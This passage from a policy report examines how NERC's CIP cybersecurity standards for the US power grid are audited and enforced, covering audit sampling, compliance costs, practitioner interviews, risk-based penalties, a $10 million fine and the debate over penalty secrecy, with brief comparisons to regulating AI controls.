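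The new standards would set objectives, such as limiting access to the people who need it for their work or protecting settings that affect security. Each utility would write a plan to meet them and choose its own controls. The proposal therefore resembles CIP-013 on a much larger scale, with many of the same open questions. Morgan Lewis expects more uncertainty about what the rules mean and says utilities may struggle to prove compliance, especially if the evidence belongs to a cloud provider. A utility may need a contract that requires the provider to keep logs, cooperate with audits and report changes.

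Letting companies choose also creates a risk that a utility will pick the series under which a weak system is more likely to pass. An auditor would need some basis for objecting, and NERC has not yet settled how companies should draw the boundary between systems under different series or justify their choice.

The proposal was still at an early stage in April 2026. Companies broadly supported it but wanted to see draft wording and examples. NERC also planned an additional standard on the cloud, not yet drafted, that would divide responsibilities between utilities and providers and cover data held in other countries. NERC had given the project high priority and aimed to finish by the end of 2027. FERC would then have to approve the standards, and utilities would probably get time to prepare, so few are likely to be using them before the end of the decade.

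### What flexible rules demand

A regulator needs the expertise to judge a company's risk plan and a rule that lets it act on that judgment. The meat inspectors in Coglianese and Lazer's account could not tell a company that its plan was poor. FERC's staff evidently could judge supplier plans, but the text of CIP-013 gave them little basis for recording the weaknesses they found as violations. The regulator should also publish examples of plans it found inadequate, so that companies can learn the standard before they fail it. The six Regional Entities would need to reach similar judgments, or a plan that passed in one region could fail in another.

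Approving plans in advance, as TSA does, would catch more poor plans. It would also take a lot of staff time, and an approval can become an excuse if the plan later proves inadequate. Regulators could limit the work by reserving approval for systems whose failure would do the most damage.

A large utility can assign a team to design its controls and may buy enough from a vendor to get its questions answered. A small operator may be able to do neither, so it can't really make the choices a flexible rule gives it. In practice it will copy somebody's template. Copying can help, since NATF's guidance seems to have improved many supplier plans, but a copied plan may not fit the equipment it is supposed to protect.

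Healey suggests varying the rules by operators' ability, as international banking rules did when they let sophisticated banks use their own methods to measure some risks. Small operators could follow a fixed list, while a company that wanted to depart from it would have to show that its method worked at least as well. The regulator would have to keep the list current, which NERC has found hard.

Public power utilities proposed another remedy during the debate over supplier answers. They wanted NERC or the government to approve a common set of security protocols for vendors, so that each utility would not have to investigate the same company separately. Other participants suggested a shared library of vendor information. FERC saw potential value in the library and encouraged NERC to consider it, but did not order one. For AI, an expert body could test a widely used model once and share the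 results with every operator that bought the model. A small water company would then have to check only what the shared test could not cover, such as which of its pumps the model can control and whether its staff can switch the model off.

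## Proving compliance to an auditor

A utility has to prove that it follows the CIP rules, whether a rule names a control or lets the utility choose one. An audit takes just over a year from the first notice to the final report, and auditors rely mostly on records that the utility supplies.

### From notice to finding

The auditors work for the Regional Entity. The table shows the schedule in ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Engagement Timelines* (2025).

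| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 270 days before the opening meeting | ReliabilityFirst tells the utility that it will face an audit |
| 170 days before | The audit team decides which requirements to examine |
| 120 days before | The utility receives the formal notice |
| 105 days before | The utility returns its inventories of equipment and people |
| 90 days before | The auditors send the list of items they have picked to check |
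| 60 days before | All evidence is due |
| 7 to 14 days after | The auditors finish reviewing the evidence and meet the utility |
| 100 days after that meeting | The utility and NERC receive the final report |

An audit covers only some of the requirements. WECC's template *Audit Notification Letter* explains that WECC, the Regional Entity for the western grid, chooses them based on the utility's role and the risk it poses to the grid. Auditors can add more at any point if the evidence gives them reason to.

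NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) explains the spreadsheet that all the Regional Entities can use to request evidence. In the first round, the utility sends its written procedures and fills in inventories of its sites, computers, purchases, security incidents and people with access. The computer inventory has about 30 columns, including each machine's network address, operating system and impact rating. The auditors can ask why the utility decided that CIP didn't cover certain devices. They also request an overview of the tools the utility uses to support compliance, which would include any AI tools.

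In the second round, the auditors pick items from the inventories and ask for proof that the utility did the required work on them. If a utility lists 1,200 computers and the auditors want to check its patch reviews, under NERC's *ERO Sampling Handbook* (2015) they would draw 33 at random and request the patch records for those. A utility with 50 computers would supply records for 23, and one with nine or fewer would supply them for all. These sample sizes are meant to give 95 percent confidence with a margin of error of 10 percentage points, though auditors may use other sizes if they document why. NERC now keeps its sampling guidance in a longer audit manual. ReliabilityFirst announced the eighth version of that manual in February 2026, so the current numbers may differ.

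During the audit, the utility must have its own experts available to answer questions about the evidence. Two to six auditors typically take part in each site visit. For a utility with five or more sites, the 2015 handbook suggests visiting four, or fewer if distance or time is a problem.

The auditors present their preliminary findings at a closing meeting, and ReliabilityFirst later gives the utility 30 days to comment on a draft report. If the final report includes possible violations, the utility first receives a nonpublic version. ReliabilityFirst sends the public version only after it has dealt with all the possible violations.

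### What records can show

NERC's *ERO Enterprise Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Manual* (2020), an earlier edition of the audit manual, says the purpose of this work is to give reasonable assurance that companies comply with the standards. Whether a company complies is a narrower question than whether an attacker could get in. "Testing" also has a narrower meaning than an engineer might expect. NERC defined it in 2015 as a way of evaluating evidence from a registered entity, so an auditor can "test" a patching program without touching the computers it covers.

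The table compares typical records with tests that would show more directly whether a control works.

| Control | Record an auditor can check | Test of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Dated reviews and installation records | Scan the computer for known flaws |
| Removing a former employee's access | The dates the person left and the access ended | Try the old login |
| Firewall | The approved list of permitted connections | Attempt a forbidden connection |
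| Backups | A log of completed backups | Restore the system on spare equipment |
| Incident response | The plan, and notes from a planned exercise | Hold an exercise without warning |

Auditors can do more than review documents. WECC lists observation and testing among the ways it may examine how a utility checks its own work. But some of the tests in the table could disrupt running equipment, and a small team couldn't do many of them in a week or two.

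A random sample of records is good at exposing widespread neglect, but it often misses rare gaps, and an intruder might need only one neglected computer. If a tenth of a large utility's computers had gaps in their patch records, a sample of 33 would include at least one of them about 97 percent of the time. If only one in 100 had a gap, the auditors would miss all the gaps about 72 percent of the time.

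The sample also comes from the utility's own inventory, so it can't include a computer that the inventory omits. The handbook tells auditors to check that the inventory is complete. At a substation, they can compare it with the equipment in the racks, but they visit only a few sites.

The utility also learns about the audit nine months ahead and, a month before the evidence is due, which items the auditors picked. Even for smaller spot checks, ReliabilityFirst gives at least 35 days' notice before the evidence is due. Staff therefore have time to fix problems on the selected computers before anyone visits, though they can't honestly supply a review they skipped last year.

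Auditors look partly at a document's form. NERC lists letterhead, structure, approvals and change history under the heading "Quality of Evidence". These help an auditor establish who approved a document and when it changed, but a document can have all four even if the procedure it describes is useless.

ReliabilityFirst's *The Lighthouse*, a series for companies with low-impact systems, shows how one short requirement can generate several documents. A company must identify a senior manager for CIP by name and document any change within 30 days. A record that gives only the name Jane Smith appears to meet the wording, but ReliabilityFirst considers it very weak evidence. Auditors would ask for further documents to establish when the company appointed Smith, whether it employs another Jane Smith, and which registered entity the appointment covers. Even with those documents, the file wouldn't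 show whether Smith does the job.

Texas RE's *Reliability 101 Initial Engagement Submissions* lists "data dumping", or sending everything, among the things to avoid, along with missing evidence and evidence that doesn't fit together.

### What 22 practitioners reported

Between May and July 2024, Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 people in the US industry, for about an hour each, about what this is like in practice. Nineteen had applied the standards at a utility, 11 had helped draft them, 10 had worked as consultants and 8 as auditors. Many had done more than one of these jobs. On average, they had 15 years of experience with the standards.

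| View | People out of 22 |
|---|---|
| The standards provide a baseline of security | 22 |
| Preparing for an audit takes a great deal of time | 22 |
| It is unclear which incidents a utility must report | 22 |
| Auditors need to know the industry and its equipment | 20 |
| Most of the standards are very prescriptive | 19 |
| Exact rules may not suit every utility | 18 |
| Utilities lack the money or staff to apply the standards well | 18 |
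| Exact rules become outdated without frequent updates | 16 |
| Some utilities pull staff from operations to prepare for audits | 16 |
| Some auditors know office computing but not control equipment | 16 |
| Outcome-based standards can be challenging for utilities | 14 |
| The standards allow no deviation at all | 14 |
| Audit preparation is not worth the effort for security | 10 |
| Utilities hold mock audits | 9 |
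| Exact wording is necessary for a shared understanding | 8 |
| Small utilities need detailed instructions | 7 |

Many of these people disliked exact rules but also found flexible ones hard to work with. Six said that outcome-based standards make audits more complex and exhausting, because the utility and the auditor may interpret them differently. One participant, who had been an auditor, worked at a utility and served on a drafting team, preferred exact wording for this reason. This person said that a utility that disagrees with its auditor does not want a legal fight and has already lost if it goes to court.

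The strongest complaints were about specific tasks. A participant who had done all four jobs called the 35-day patch review probably the biggest waste of time. Many software makers don't say which patches fix security holes, so the utility's staff have to sort the patches themselves and document the result before the deadline.

One participant in the study thought a company had spent 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. This is a single case recalled from memory, and the paper doesn't give the company's size. Six people mentioned that utilities hire consultants to help with an audit or to cover the daily work while their own staff prepare.

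Utilities prepare for audits partly by rehearsing them. One consultant described running mock audits by playing a hostile auditor, a neutral one and an overly friendly one who tries "to get them talking about stuff they should not be talking about". *Preparing for Your NERC Audit Checklist*, from the compliance company Certrec, recommends making the rehearsal as realistic as possible, with staged interviews and an extra request for evidence. It also advises utilities to report any violation they find before the audit notice arrives, so that it doesn't become an audit finding.

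A mock audit can uncover a missing record, or a control that stopped working, while it can still be fixed. But it can also teach engineers to give short, safe answers. Interviews are one of the few ways an auditor can discover that staff never read a procedure, and they are much less useful if staff have practiced what not to mention. Another participant compared an audit to a legal proceeding in which saying the wrong thing can be damaging. Four people said that auditors who focus on finding violations discourage utilities from speaking openly.

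Thirteen participants wanted longer deadlines for tasks such as patching and log reviews, and twelve wanted simpler ways to collect evidence. Fourteen discussed setting the time between audits by past performance, so that a utility with a clean audit would wait longer for the next one. That would save work, but it would also reward a utility whose records were better than its security. Twelve saw promise in audits that focus on the equipment whose loss would do the most damage, while six foresaw difficulties, such as auditors who couldn't judge the risk.

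The study has serious limits as a measure of industry opinion. Sahin and colleagues recruited people through LinkedIn, industry mailing lists and personal contacts, and asked participants to suggest others. They were looking for problems to fix, so many of their questions were about challenges. They acknowledge that the large share of people with utility experience may have skewed the results. Seven of the eight people who had worked as auditors had also worked for utilities, and many of the complaints about auditors came from people whose work auditors had examined.

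The numbers also aren't survey results, because Sahin and colleagues skipped questions that didn't fit a participant's job and counted the themes that came up in conversation. Ten people said audit preparation wasn't worth the effort, but the other 12 may have agreed without saying so. The researchers describe their findings as illustrative rather than representative. Still, the complaints are harder to dismiss because they came from experienced people who supported the rules.

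### Why 99.9 percent is not enough

One participant pointed out that a utility can be 99.9 percent effective at patching and managing changes and still be noncompliant, because every miss can be a violation. The arithmetic shows how hard a perfect record is to achieve. Suppose a utility has 160 computers and reviews the patches for each one every 35 days. Over three years, it has to complete about 5,000 reviews. If the staff do 99.9 percent of them correctly, the expected number of misses is

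5,000 × 0.001 = 5.

If each review has the same chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of no misses at all is

0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7 percent. To have even odds of a perfect record, the staff could afford to miss only about one review in 7,200.

In practice, misses tend to come in groups. If somebody leaves a computer off the schedule, the staff will miss every review of it until they notice. At the same average error rate, the chance of a perfect record is therefore higher than 0.7 percent, but a utility that does make a mistake will have more violations to report.

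An audit would probably not find five scattered misses. Auditors who drew 33 of the 5,000 reviews at random would catch at least one miss only about 3 percent of the time. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on utilities reporting themselves, and ReliabilityFirst tells them to report a violation as soon as they identify it. A utility that searches hard for its own mistakes will have a worse record than an equally careless one that doesn't look. A participant in Sahin and colleagues' study said that punishing small things breaks trust and makes people want to hide what they are doing.

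If the rule tolerated a miss rate of 1 percent, a utility could use the whole allowance on the computers that are hardest to patch, which may be the ones an attacker would most like to reach. The regulator could prevent this by allowing misses only on less important equipment, but then companies and auditors would have to agree on which equipment qualifies. NERC instead keeps the strict rule and can choose not to penalize minimal-risk misses, though the utility still has to record and fix each one.

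### What the paperwork costs

FERC estimated in the Federal Register (2026) that CIP paperwork takes US companies 833,369 hours a year, about the work of 400 full-time employees, and costs them $64.4 million.

| Standards | Companies | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-003 (security policy and low-impact systems) | 1,579 | 384,635 |
| CIP-002 and CIP-004 to CIP-011 | 400 | 240,000 |
| CIP-015 (monitoring inside networks) | 400 | 136,000 |
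| CIP-012 (links between control centers) | 1,460 | 60,092 |
| CIP-013 (suppliers) | 400 | 12,000 |
| CIP-014 (physical attacks) | 321 | 642 |

The second row covers nine standards, including the patch, password and baseline rules, and comes to 600 hours a year per company. A company subject to every standard in the table would spend about 1,300 hours a year, less than two-thirds of one full-time job. That seems low for a large utility. One participant in the Sahin study said most utilities have a compliance team or hire consultants, and described a full-time team that responds to auditors. The 2,000 hours that one company reportedly spent gathering evidence are also more than three times FERC's yearly figure for the second row.

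FERC's $64.4 million figure counts only staff time, at $77.30 an hour including benefits, the average for a manager and an electrical engineer. It leaves out consultants' fees, software and equipment. It also leaves out the security work that employees postpone while they prepare evidence, which worried many of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed.

Some of the numbers are questionable. FERC lists 1,460 companies under CIP-012 but multiplies the hours by only 724 responses. Counting every company would add about 61,000 hours. But the total already includes 136,000 hours for CIP-015, which isn't mandatory yet.

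Even if the true cost were ten times FERC's estimate, it would be about 0.13 percent of the size of the US power industry, which Sahin and colleagues put at nearly $500 billion. The sector can afford that, but skilled workers are harder to replace, and eight of the participants described a shortage as older employees retire. The figure of $77.30 an hour understates the burden of gathering evidence when the work falls to the only engineer who understands a substation's control equipment.

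### The case for keeping records

The manager of a utility with 1,200 computers can't watch every patch review. Without records, neither the manager nor the auditor knows whether the reviews took place. An engineer who fixes every vulnerability without keeping records may have made the grid safer, but the next engineer has to repeat the work before relying on it. Records are especially valuable when experienced people retire.

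A record also gives an auditor a specific claim to disprove, as a signed declaration does under the EU's AI Act. If an employee signs a statement that a patch is installed on a particular computer, an auditor can check that computer.

This defense applies better to some records than to others. A utility's own staff would want a current list of the software on each machine even if auditors never came. They probably wouldn't want a second copy on letterhead, or a document showing which of several people with the same name is in charge. Utilities and regulators could save time by cutting records that only auditors use.

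Sahin and colleagues recommend more automation, partly because many utilities still collect evidence by hand in spreadsheets and Word documents. Software that reads settings directly from a computer checks the machine and produces a record at the same time, so it offers better evidence than an employee's statement. Cost has limited its use, especially at small utilities, and the software can miss a computer that nobody has connected to it.

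The Regional Entities are also paying more attention to internal controls, the checks that a company runs on its own work. For patching, an internal control could be an automatic warning on day 30, or a second employee who checks the patch log against the computers. In *How the Internal Controls Task Force Looks at Internal Controls*, Braun and Elliott (2025) use the term "casual compliance" for a utility that passes its audit without such checks. They warn against concluding from a clean audit that a company is doing everything right. Braun works for Texas RE and Elliott for WECC, two of the Regional Entities that run the audits, so the auditors evidently know that a clean audit doesn't prove this.

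Lacking internal controls is not in itself a violation, but utilities with good controls can get lighter oversight and a simpler process for minor violations. By February 2026, NERC had published a guide to how it assesses these controls, according to ReliabilityFirst.

Examining internal controls could easily create another layer of paperwork, since a company can document a second check without really doing it, just as it can with the first. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* describes a similar problem. One way to avoid this is to ask what the second check has caught. If staff complete 99.9 percent of 5,000 patch reviews correctly, a careful second employee should find about five mistakes. If the log shows none, the auditor has a good reason to inspect the computers. But a utility will keep an honest log of its mistakes only if it expects reasonable treatment from the auditors who read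 it.

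## What happens to violations

An effective second check will find missed patch reviews, which the utility must then report. Most of these reports lead to a correction and no fine. NERC calls any recorded failure to meet a requirement a noncompliance, whether someone signed a form a day late or left a control center unlocked.

### From discovery to closure

Suppose a utility discovers in May that somebody left a server off the patch schedule in January, so staff have missed three reviews of it. The utility sends its Regional Entity a self-report explaining what went wrong, how long it lasted and how the company will fix it. If the Regional Entity trusts a company to catch its own mistakes, it may let the company log minor ones and submit the log periodically. If an auditor finds the problem first, the case then follows the same steps.

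The Regional Entity checks that the requirement applied to the company and then rates the risk as minimal, moderate or serious. The rating depends on what could have happened during the gap and which other protections were working. If the forgotten server only stores old weather data behind two firewalls, the risk is probably minimal. If it can open circuit breakers and attackers were already exploiting one of the unpatched flaws, the risk could be serious. The rating largely determines which of four routes the case takes.

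| Route | Usual risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal | The company fixes the problem and pays nothing |
| Find, fix, track and report (FFT) | Minimal or moderate | The company fixes the problem and pays nothing |
| Spreadsheet notice of penalty | Minimal or moderate | Usually a fine, with a short explanation in a table |
| Full notice of penalty | Serious, or many violations together | Usually a fine, with a detailed settlement |

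A minimal rating doesn't guarantee lenient treatment. In a July notice, NERC (2019) described a company that had brought a facility back into service without making sure it met the standards. The Regional Entity for the northeast rated the violation minimal but refused to treat it as a compliance exception, because the company had lacked diligence and shown little awareness of the rules. A company that repeats a mistake can also face a harsher enforcement process or a larger fine.

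Most penalties result from settlements between the company and the Regional Entity, and a company can settle without admitting the violation. A committee of NERC's board approves the settlement. NERC then files a notice of penalty with FERC, which has 30 days to take up the case before the penalty takes effect. *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine* (Sobczak, 2019) reports that FERC has rarely changed a penalty at this stage.

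### Why NERC stopped treating every violation alike

In the first years of mandatory standards, even a trivial violation could lead to a formal filing with FERC. If each of the roughly 400 companies subject to the patch rule missed five reviews in three years, as the utility in the earlier example did, that one rule would produce about 670 cases a year.

In September 2011, NERC asked FERC for a shorter process, arguing that the existing one took too much time away from serious violations. FERC approved the FFT route in 2012, at first only for minimal-risk violations, and let NERC extend it to some moderate-risk ones in 2013. Compliance exceptions followed in 2015. The Regional Entities have increasingly used both routes since then, according to NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025), which covers the first half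 of that year.

This risk-based enforcement left the patch rule as prescriptive as before and changed only what happens to a company that breaks it. A company that expects no fine for a small mistake has less reason to hide it, but may also have less reason to prevent it. The power to penalize a careless company for a minimal-risk violation is meant to limit that second effect.

FERC and NERC staff review a sample of the penalty-free cases every year. They found no issues in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025). This is some evidence that the Regional Entities apply the criteria properly, but the reviewers rely on evidence that the Regional Entities supply, so they could easily miss it if a company understated a violation. FERC has also rejected some proposals to streamline enforcement further, which it thought might weaken enforcement, according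 to RTO Insider's *FERC Partially Rejects NERC CMEP Changes*.

### Why FERC kept self-correction out of the rules

NERC also tried to make the rules more forgiving. Under seventeen requirements in version 5 of the CIP standards, companies were to carry out their duties in a way that "identifies, assesses, and corrects" deficiencies. A missed patch review would not have been a violation in itself. A company would have broken the rule only if it failed to look for its mistakes or correct them. This would have rewarded companies for checking their own work instead of requiring a perfect record.

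In November 2013, FERC approved version 5 in Order No. 791 but told NERC to remove or rewrite this wording. FERC supported moving away from zero tolerance and wanted companies to have strong internal controls. But it objected that the wording was too vague to enforce consistently, because auditors had no way to distinguish an adequate process for self-correction from a poor one. It preferred that NERC handle minor violations through its enforcement process.

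Suppose a company reviews the patches for the same ten machines two weeks late every time, notices the delay and catches up. It has identified, assessed and corrected every deficiency. Based on the wording, one auditor might conclude that the process works, and another that the company has given itself a 49-day deadline.

NERC removed the wording before companies had to comply with version 5, leaving a strict rule with lenient treatment of small violations. To a company, this can feel much the same as a lenient rule, but it makes a large difference to the regulator. Under the rejected wording, a company might never have reported a mistake it had corrected, because the mistake wouldn't have been a violation. With compliance exceptions, the Regional Entity receives a record of each mistake and can notice when the same ten machines are late again.

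FERC (2026) similarly insisted on reports of each exception under the virtualization standards. Reporting even trivial mistakes adds to companies' paperwork, but I think FERC made the right choice in 2013, mainly because before relaxing a rule, a regulator needs to know how often companies break it and what happens when they do.

### The latest figures

NERC's totals cover all its reliability standards, including rules on trees near power lines and on equipment maintenance. The table combines NERC's figures for the first half of 2025 with full-year figures from RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). It also includes one regional figure, through July 23, 2026, from ReliabilityFirst's *Risk and Compliance Committee Agenda* (2026).

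| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| New noncompliances, all standards | 863, similar to the same months of 2024 | First half of 2025 |
| Five most-reported CIP standards together | More than 800 | 2025 |
| Most-reported standard outside CIP (PRC-005, on maintaining protective equipment) | 89 | 2025 |
| Most-reported CIP standards | CIP-007, CIP-010 and CIP-004 | First half of 2025 |
| Found by the companies themselves | Nearly 80% | First half of 2025 |
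| Moderate or serious risk, among cases processed | Less than 10% | First half of 2025 |
| Compliance exceptions and FFTs, among cases processed | About 78% | ReliabilityFirst's region, 2026 to July 23 |
| Change in the backlog | Down nearly 50% | 2025 |

Five CIP standards accounted for nearly half of all reported noncompliances, assuming the second half of 2025 resembled the first. This is partly because companies must perform the required tasks so often. NERC expects more violations of rules that require frequent action, and the three most-reported CIP standards require frequent patch reviews, baseline updates and access checks.

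These cases are not all trivial. CIP-007 also accounted for more of the moderate-risk cases that NERC processed in the first half of 2025 than any other CIP standard. Even if the standard's paperwork is tedious, a lapse under it can give an attacker a way in.

By mid-2025, enforcement staff had assigned a cause to about 1,800 cases. Over 40 percent of the causes fell into two categories: controls that failed to prevent the mistake, and missing or deficient policies and procedures. The second category shows that a company can have too little paperwork as well as too much. But regulators who look for a document to blame when something goes wrong will often find one, so the figure may overstate how much better documents would have helped.

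ReliabilityFirst's share of penalty-free cases looks low compared with NERC's figure for moderate and serious risk, but the two figures cover different periods and areas. The remaining 22 percent in ReliabilityFirst's region may also include cases it dismissed, not only cases that led to a penalty.

Its yearly totals show how a backlog builds up and shrinks. They cover all NERC standards.

| Year | New violations | Violations processed |
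|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 412 | 362 |
| 2022 | 532 | 371 |
| 2023 | 391 | 408 |
| 2024 | 372 | 420 |
| 2025 | 475 | 489 |
| 2026, to July 23 | 251 | 301 |

ReliabilityFirst's backlog grew by 211 cases in 2021 and 2022 and has shrunk by 129 since. It is also closing cases faster. From 2022 to 2024 it closed 37 cases in under 180 days, about 3 percent of those it processed. Since the start of 2025 it has closed 228 that quickly, or 29 percent.

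Other regions report similar progress. Ward, who directs enforcement at the Midwest's Regional Entity, writes in *MRO Achieves Record Efficiency in Noncompliance Processing; Realignment Set for 2026* that the organization has cut its backlog by 82 percent in five years. Ward credits changes to internal procedures and describes a pilot program with NERC and FERC that has sped up the handling of low-risk cases.

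A slow case doesn't always leave the grid exposed, because companies usually fix the problem before the Regional Entity closes the case. NERC reports that over five years, about 80 percent of completed fixes took six months or less from the date the violation was reported. That figure leaves out unfinished fixes, which probably include some of the slowest. Delay still makes it harder to learn from a violation, since the people who remember it may have moved on.

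### A $10 million fine

NERC's largest known CIP case arose from many ordinary lapses. On January 25, 2019, NERC published a redacted 765-page notice proposing a $10 million penalty for 127 violations, most of which occurred between 2015 and 2018. NERC withheld the company's name, but E&E News and The Wall Street Journal identified it as Duke Energy, one of the largest US power companies, according to SecurityWeek's *U.S. Energy Firm Fined $10 Million for Security Failures*.

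NERC rated 13 of the violations serious and most of the others moderate. The serious ones included misconfigured firewalls, shared passwords, inaccurate configuration baselines, and patches the company had failed to install for months or years. Nobody is known to have used any of them to cause a blackout.

In several incidents in the notice, people didn't follow a written control. On July 26, 2017, three technicians went to a site to change the passwords on relays, the devices that cut the power when they detect a fault. The site had a dedicated laptop for this work. Sobczak reports that they used their ordinary company laptops instead, overlooking labels that read "Not permitted for communication with CIP Cyber Devices". In another case, a manager fired an employee but didn't tell the IT help desk, so the employee kept access to a sensitive system for three more days.

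An auditor could have confirmed that the labels and the special laptop existed without discovering how the technicians worked. The company reported most of the violations itself, but auditors found more than a dozen that it had missed. The case therefore offers some support for both self-reporting and outside audits.

NERC blamed management as well as individual employees. In its notice, NERC said managers had "passively accepted" earlier violations and allowed a culture in which the problems continued for over five years, according to Steptoe's *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*. Departments also communicated poorly with one another. Earl Shockley, a former NERC executive, told Sobczak that the company's approach to CIP was "ad hoc, informal, inconsistent, chaotic".

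NERC also concluded that the violations collectively posed a serious risk. Reed Smith's *NERC's enforcement power* (2019) points out that the number of violations can create a serious risk even if each is less serious on its own. Risk-based enforcement needs this kind of judgment, because otherwise a Regional Entity could close a hundred minor cases one by one and never ask why the same company had so many.

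Duke's revenue in 2018 was about $24.5 billion, according to its annual report. If the press identified the company correctly, the fine was about 0.04 percent of a year's revenue. Federal law would have allowed a far larger fine, since the maximum was over $1 million per violation per day.

Comparing the fine with the cost of compliance is a better way to judge deterrence. Spread over four years, the fine came to $2.5 million a year, enough to pay about 16 full-time employees at the $77.30 an hour that FERC uses for CIP paperwork. A company with sites in several states might easily need more than 16 extra people to follow the rules properly. If the fine had been the only consequence, neglecting the rules could have been cheaper than complying with them.

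Besides paying the fine, the company agreed to create a central department to oversee CIP, buy new tools for tracking equipment and access, hold yearly compliance drills and train staff at three levels. These measures probably cost more than the fine, though the company should arguably have been paying for many of them already. Some, such as the tools that monitor configurations, could reduce the risk directly, while a compliance drill might only improve the results of the next audit.

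The previous record for a CIP penalty was $2.7 million, in 2018. Several people told Sobczak that the penalized company was PG&E, which had left sensitive data accessible online for nearly three months. The largest penalty under NERC's other standards is the $25 million that Florida Power & Light agreed to pay in 2009 over a blackout the year before.

Most CIP fines are much smaller. In *Duke Energy Notice of Penalty Docket Shut Down!* (2019), Michael Mabee, who campaigns for stricter grid security, counted 255 CIP penalty cases between July 2010 and August 2019, with fines totaling $35.8 million. The $10 million case accounts for 28 percent of that, and the other 254 average about $102,000 each. Mabee notes that the industry spent four times the nine-year total on lobbying and political contributions in 2018 alone. This shows the industry could afford larger fines, but it doesn't help much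 in estimating how large they would have to be to change a company's behavior.

The $10 million settlement appears to be the largest CIP penalty made public. NERC stopped publishing individual CIP penalties in 2020, so outsiders can't tell whether it has imposed a larger one since.

### What enforcement counts leave out

In the western region, companies' reports of their own CIP violations have risen by 50 percent in four years, according to the May edition of WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026). Violations of the patch rule and the physical security rules rose notably. Companies may be breaking the rules more often, or they may have become better at noticing violations. WECC lists stronger internal controls among the causes of self-reports, along with new versions of the standards and problems that affect several related companies at once.

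Growth may also explain some of it. The February edition of WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) says an increasing share of reports under the most-reported standards comes from companies with medium inherent risk, especially operators that are rapidly adding solar, wind and battery plants. A company that doubles its equipment could report twice as many violations without becoming more careless.

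NERC treats many self-reports as a sign that companies have good controls for detecting mistakes. That is reasonable, but if a regulator also treats fewer reports as a sign of better compliance, the number of reports can never show failure. To tell changes in detection from changes in compliance, NERC would need to know how many tasks the companies performed, because its totals don't distinguish five missed patch reviews out of 5,000 from five out of 50.

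Similarly, the nearly 80 percent of violations that companies found is a share of discovered violations, and nobody knows how many went undiscovered. A self-report also doesn't prove that a company's everyday controls caught the mistake. In an April notice, NERC (2019) described ten violations that a company had reported itself. The company discovered all ten while preparing for a CIP audit, so the coming audit was part of the reason they were found.

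Regional Entities could estimate the missing number by comparing what auditors find with what companies had already reported. For example, if auditors checked a random sample of patch reviews from the two years before they announced the audit and found 20 misses, 15 of which the company had reported before the announcement, the company probably reports about three-quarters of its misses. The estimate would be rough, and a single company's sample would often contain too few misses to be useful. Combining the results of many audits would show whether self-reporting was improving, which the present totals cannot show.

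Another useful measure is how quickly a company finds its mistakes, which WECC already tracks. A company that discovers a missed patch review after ten days has better controls than one that takes two years, whichever reports more violations. But a company could improve its average by reporting many recent, trivial mistakes, so the regulator would have to compare similar cases.

The counts also depend on where auditors look. NERC's yearly monitoring plan lists the requirements that Regional Entities should concentrate on, and Ampyx Cyber reports that CIP-012, the standard on links between control centers, is not on the list for 2027. If auditors find fewer violations of CIP-012 that year, the links may be no safer. Mabee found only four enforcement actions under CIP-014, the physical security standard, by August 2019. That could reflect good compliance, light enforcement or a rule that required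 so little that it was hard to break.

The risk ratings are judgments as well. The Regional Entity bases them partly on the company's own description of the violation, and the company benefits from a lower rating. Most cases probably carry little risk, since most of the tasks are routine and the equipment has other protections. Outsiders can't check the ratings because they see only the totals, not the individual cases.

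### Secrecy and its costs

NERC's main argument for secrecy is that a penalty notice can help attackers find a company's weaknesses. In February 2019, it objected to a Freedom of Information Act request for a set of penalty notices, arguing that full notices contain information about critical infrastructure or could otherwise put a company's security at risk (NERC, 2019). The danger was plausible in the $10 million case because some of the weaknesses were still unfixed when NERC published the notice. Companies might also report fewer of their mistakes if each report could lead to bad publicity.

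Critics argue that secrecy protects the companies and their regulators from scrutiny. Mabee (2019) asked FERC to release the company's name, the full notice and the settlement agreement in a penalty case, and the advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to name the company in the $10 million case. Without names, customers and state officials can't tell whether their utility keeps breaking the rules or whether a settlement was too generous. By Mabee's count, the 255 cases involved almost 1,500 violators, and none of their names appeared in the public case files. FERC had released four names in response to Mabee's information requests.

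Mabee also found redactions in cases unrelated to cybersecurity, including at least four about trees near western power lines. These redactions are hard to defend on NERC's grounds, since an attacker gains little from learning that a utility trimmed its trees too late. Mabee claims more broadly that secrecy has reduced companies' incentive to fix security problems. This is plausible but unproven, since companies still face fines and closer monitoring, and nobody has compared how they behave with and without publicity.

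In the $10 million case, NERC published long descriptions of the weaknesses, assuming nobody would learn whose they were. Reporters soon identified a company, so anyone could connect the descriptions with a name. FERC staff later acknowledged that detailed notices, combined with the possible release of names, might not properly balance security and transparency.

In August 2019, FERC and NERC staff proposed publishing each violator's name, the standards it had violated and the size of its penalty, while keeping the technical details confidential. That would have let the public identify repeat offenders without showing attackers how to get in. Many in the industry objected that even a name could attract attackers. In September 2020, the staffs decided to keep CIP penalty filings entirely confidential, including the names and the details that the public used to get.

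In its February 2019 objection, NERC did not oppose releasing one old notice, because the company was no longer on its register and the facilities had changed owners and were not operating. By the same reasoning, a notice becomes much less dangerous once the company has fixed the weaknesses. A regulator could therefore strike a better compromise by publishing names and penalties after confirming the repairs, while withholding details that still apply to equipment elsewhere.

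A regulator of AI controls would have to be more careful with those details, because many operators may use the same vendor's model. Even after one operator fixed a flaw, publishing it would be unsafe while others still had it. But those operators would need to know about the flaw quickly, so the regulator would have to warn them privately long before it named the penalized company.

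## Whether the mandates made the grid more secure

Violation counts measure how often companies break the rules, but not whether the rules make it harder for an attacker to black out the grid. The best test would be to compare similar companies with and without the rules, but no published study appears to have done this for NERC CIP. The strongest evidence on security mandates comes from US hospitals, where researchers can count failures because the law requires hospitals to disclose data breaches. The evidence on power companies comes from a recent attack in Poland, audits, interviews and a short list of known incidents.

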